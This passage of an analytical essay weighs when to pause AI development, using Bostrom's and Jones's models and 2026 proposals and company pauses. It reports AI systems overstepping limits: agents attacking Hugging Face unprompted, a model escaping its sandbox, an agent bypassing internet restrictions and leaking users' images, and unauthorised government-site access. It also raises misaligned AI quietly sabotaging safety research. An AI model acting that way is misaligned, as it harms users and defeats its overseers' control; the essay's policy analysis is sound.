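Bostrom's formula for the best delay is close to the simple one above, but it includes ordinary deaths among the harms of waiting. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would remove almost all of that risk. This raises *b* from 0.5 to about 2.4 points. With a starting risk of 20 percent and *k* = 0.25, the best delay is a little over three years under Bostrom's formula and nine under the simple model. Much of the disagreement about how long to wait is therefore about whether to count the deaths of individuals or only threats to humanity as a whole, which is not a question about AI.

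The results also change if people care less about the distant future. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. Someone who values all future years equally should launch immediately, but someone who discounts them by 3 percent a year should wait 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for much less.

People alive today would also not all want the same launch date. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

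In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent under present circumstances. The criticism fits the paper's practical message better than its stated claims, since Bostrom counts only existing people and writes that his models do not support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. If future generations also count, his 2003 argument strongly supports waiting whenever waiting lowers the risk.

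*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes a middle position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Binder weighs the danger of launching it against the dangers that build up during the wait. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might tempt them to launch sooner and would not always make the world safer.

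### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a related question in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction in every year that people use it. They should stop when

value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The value of a year of life is measured here in years of consumption. The right-hand side is 10, while the left-hand side starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

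The answer depends on how quickly this value rises. Under one standard assumption, people use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming about 55 times richer. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, they stop after four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable. Bostrom notes that, in Jones's analysis, people accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

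Jones's basic example shows that higher incomes alone are a weak reason to hurry. The strongest case for speed is the hope of longer lives. The example keeps the yearly danger constant, so it doesn't show what safety research during a pause would be worth.

### When to pause

Researchers may learn more from a pause once they have the dangerous system, because they can then test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research instead of guessing how it will work. Bostrom therefore divides the time after AGI becomes possible into stages. In his scenarios, the risk first falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent for a year. After that it falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year from then on.

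If the risk were 20 percent when the system was ready, it would fall to about 14 percent in the first four months and to 10.5 percent over the next year. At the slower of the two later rates, another five years would reduce it only to about 8 percent. Most of the benefit comes early, so for a starting risk of 20 percent the best pause Bostrom finds is never longer than about 16 months. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and slowing down just before using it widely.

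He also considers pauses that end when test results are good enough instead of on a fixed date. The imagined tests are crude, since a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe would pass four times out of five. The tests still help in every scenario. In one, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk at launch slightly, because decision-makers no longer hold back systems that are probably safe.

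Pausing late is difficult because the temptation to continue is strongest then. A company that has built AGI will be close to an enormous reward, and its rivals may be only months behind. Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading company because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he acknowledges that it is unclear which company leads today and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short would not allow a 16-month pause.

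Government moratoriums and international bans could last longer, but Bostrom thinks they could also do more harm. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military programmes. A ban might become permanent, or require a dangerous amount of surveillance to enforce. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to try again when it mattered. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

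### Two older arguments about a pause

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023) that a pause would slow safety work as well, because alignment researchers learn by testing their methods on real models and would lose that feedback if the models stopped improving. She also expected a pause to push development towards less careful countries and to end in a sudden jump in capability. In the simple model, these effects would lower *k*, raise *p* and shorten *T*.

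Her point about feedback is good, but it applies less to a field with plenty left to study. Researchers can keep experimenting on existing models while nobody trains a stronger one. They would lose only what they could have learned from the stronger model, and that loss matters less the more they can still learn from existing ones.

Katja Grace argues, in the 2022 essay that also lists restrained technologies, that AI development can be slowed without a worldwide halt. Researchers can choose other projects, companies can publish less, and governments can demand precautions, and each may add a little time. She also disputes the idea that AI must be an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race gets a weapon it can use, but winning a race to build uncontrollable AI could kill the winner too. Joining such a race makes sense for a country only if its own AI would be much safer than its rival's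 and its participation doesn't make everyone else hurry.

Grace is right that a small delay can be worth having. However, several small measures may cause less total delay than they seem to, because work that one laboratory gives up may continue at another. Her argument about the race is stronger, and it does not depend on knowing how fast safety research progresses.

### The calls for slowing in 2026

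Three years after the 2023 open letter, the heads of the leading AI companies began to make a similar case. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could slow the most advanced work when safety needed time to catch up. Altman, who had rejected the 2023 letter, told his staff in September 2026 that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with other laboratories, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026).

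Employees made a narrower request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow advanced AI if necessary. Inc. Russia counted 1,178 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Someone can support this request without believing that AI should be slowed now. Having the option is valuable because nobody knows *p* or *k*, and the mechanisms would take years to build.

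The most detailed argument is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

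Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying them for alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if researchers had "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

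This is a claim about *k*. In the simple model, halving the risk takes two years if *k* is about 0.35 and one year if it is about 0.69. Amodei does not give a number for "greatly reduce", and having plenty of material to study does not guarantee quick results. Within those limits, his answer to Belrose is convincing, because her objection was much stronger when researchers had only weak models to study.

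According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wants to use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He proposes that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek an agreement with China.

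In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, values its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause without China. He asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everybody, and notes that Amodei asserts that safe AI is possible without explaining why he thinks so. These are fair questions, because if Amodei expects two years of research to matter so much, he should explain why a third year would not.

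On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as confidence in safety grew. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, points out that the proposal has few details and does not mention government.

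OpenAI has suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some gains in reasoning. Without a reliable measure, regulators cannot tell when a company has crossed the limit.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to support some restrictions. Inc. Russia mentions the concern that large developers may profit from making their systems sound dangerous, and Altman has said that some people may use real risks to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. These motives are a reason to look closely at what the companies have done, though they don't make the warnings false.

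### What the companies did with their own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some of their work for short periods:

| Company and period | What it stopped | What it reports doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned training run was also on hold in August | Secured its research environments and extended monitoring |
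| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks | Moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, developers then reward the model for completing tasks.

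OpenAI's summer pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test it. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet the necessary standards.

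The September pause followed further incidents. In one, an agent doing a search task found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used public chatbots, which leaked users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress.

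These pauses show that companies can quickly turn time into practical work, but they provide little evidence about *k*. Estimating *k* would require knowing the risk of catastrophe before and after the pauses, and the companies' accounts list only the work. Anthropic's 18,000 issues may include many trivial ones, and a high count could mean that its systems were in poor condition to begin with. Security is important because a thief could misuse a stolen model and a badly confined one could escape, but repairing a network does not show that a model has the right aims.

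The pauses were also too short to provide much evidence. Even with *k* = 0.25, a full six-week delay lowers a 20 percent risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. Lowering it by 2 points in that time would require a *k* of about 0.9. Much of the repair work was probably overdue, and a company can do overdue repairs only once, so the first weeks of a pause may be unusually productive. That would fit Bostrom's assumption that the gains come early.

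A pause by one company may hardly delay superintelligence, because its rivals carry on. According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), OpenAI says it suffered a real competitive disadvantage in September, and complains that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to the same standards. This is good evidence for coordinating pauses, though OpenAI has not published figures for the disadvantage.

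Anthropic has also promised a waiting period. After training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it can improve itself.

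Over six generations, 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to Amodei's "extra year or two". Both delays would be shorter in practice, because staff could continue the research with older models. Häggström is right about the size of Anthropic's promise, but the longer waits could make a real difference if every leading company adopted them.

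### Stronger models or more time?

AI systems increasingly help with research, including on their own safety, which can be an argument against waiting. If a stronger model makes alignment research five times faster, it may be better to build that model first and pause afterwards.

The simple model shows why. Suppose *k* is 0.1 with today's systems and would be 0.5 with a stronger one. Waiting two years now would lower a 20 percent risk by 3.6 percentage points, while waiting one year after the stronger system arrives would lower it by 7.9 points, more than twice as much. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and slow down later relies on the same reasoning.

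A model that can speed up safety research can usually speed up other AI research too. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, the extra speed doesn't help safety research catch up. Courts, legislatures and treaty negotiators still work at their old pace but have half as long to respond.

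Researchers also have to check the work AI produces. An AI system that has learned the wrong aims might produce alignment research that looks good but contains subtle mistakes, deliberate or not. Experiments with clear results, such as whether a monitor catches a planted fault, are fairly easy to check. A proposed theory of how to control systems smarter than people is much harder to judge. Work that is harder to check takes people more calendar time, however fast AI produces it.

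Stronger models are therefore a reason to wait only if developers can use them for safety research without also using them to advance capabilities. Anthropic's 14-day rule bars a new model from capability research but allows its use in safety research, so for two weeks the model mainly helps safety. The boundary will be hard to enforce, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Still, a longer restriction like this would answer part of Belrose's objection, since safety researchers would keep their access to the best systems.

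### The White House's objection

In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His objection is about which country leads rather than which company. If the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting power over the others, a delay that let China go first could do the United States more harm than any improvement in safety could make up for.

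This is a serious objection to an American pause that lasts longer than the American lead, but a much weaker one to a shorter pause. Romero thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the Western lead, and Mowshowitz also believes the United States has room for reasonable precautions. Trump's slogan also assumes the winner would control what it built. If it could not, as Grace argues, coming first would be no advantage.

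Trump's objection has little force against a joint pause, but the Chinese government is suspicious too. Romero reports that President Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. They have some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei combines the slowdown with tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Those limits would protect the American lead during a pause but make it harder to persuade China to join one.

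The White House has been more willing to accept inspection than delay. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to his proposal for independent evaluators. Such evaluators could start to provide the missing evidence about *p* and *k* without requiring anyone to stop work first. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets.
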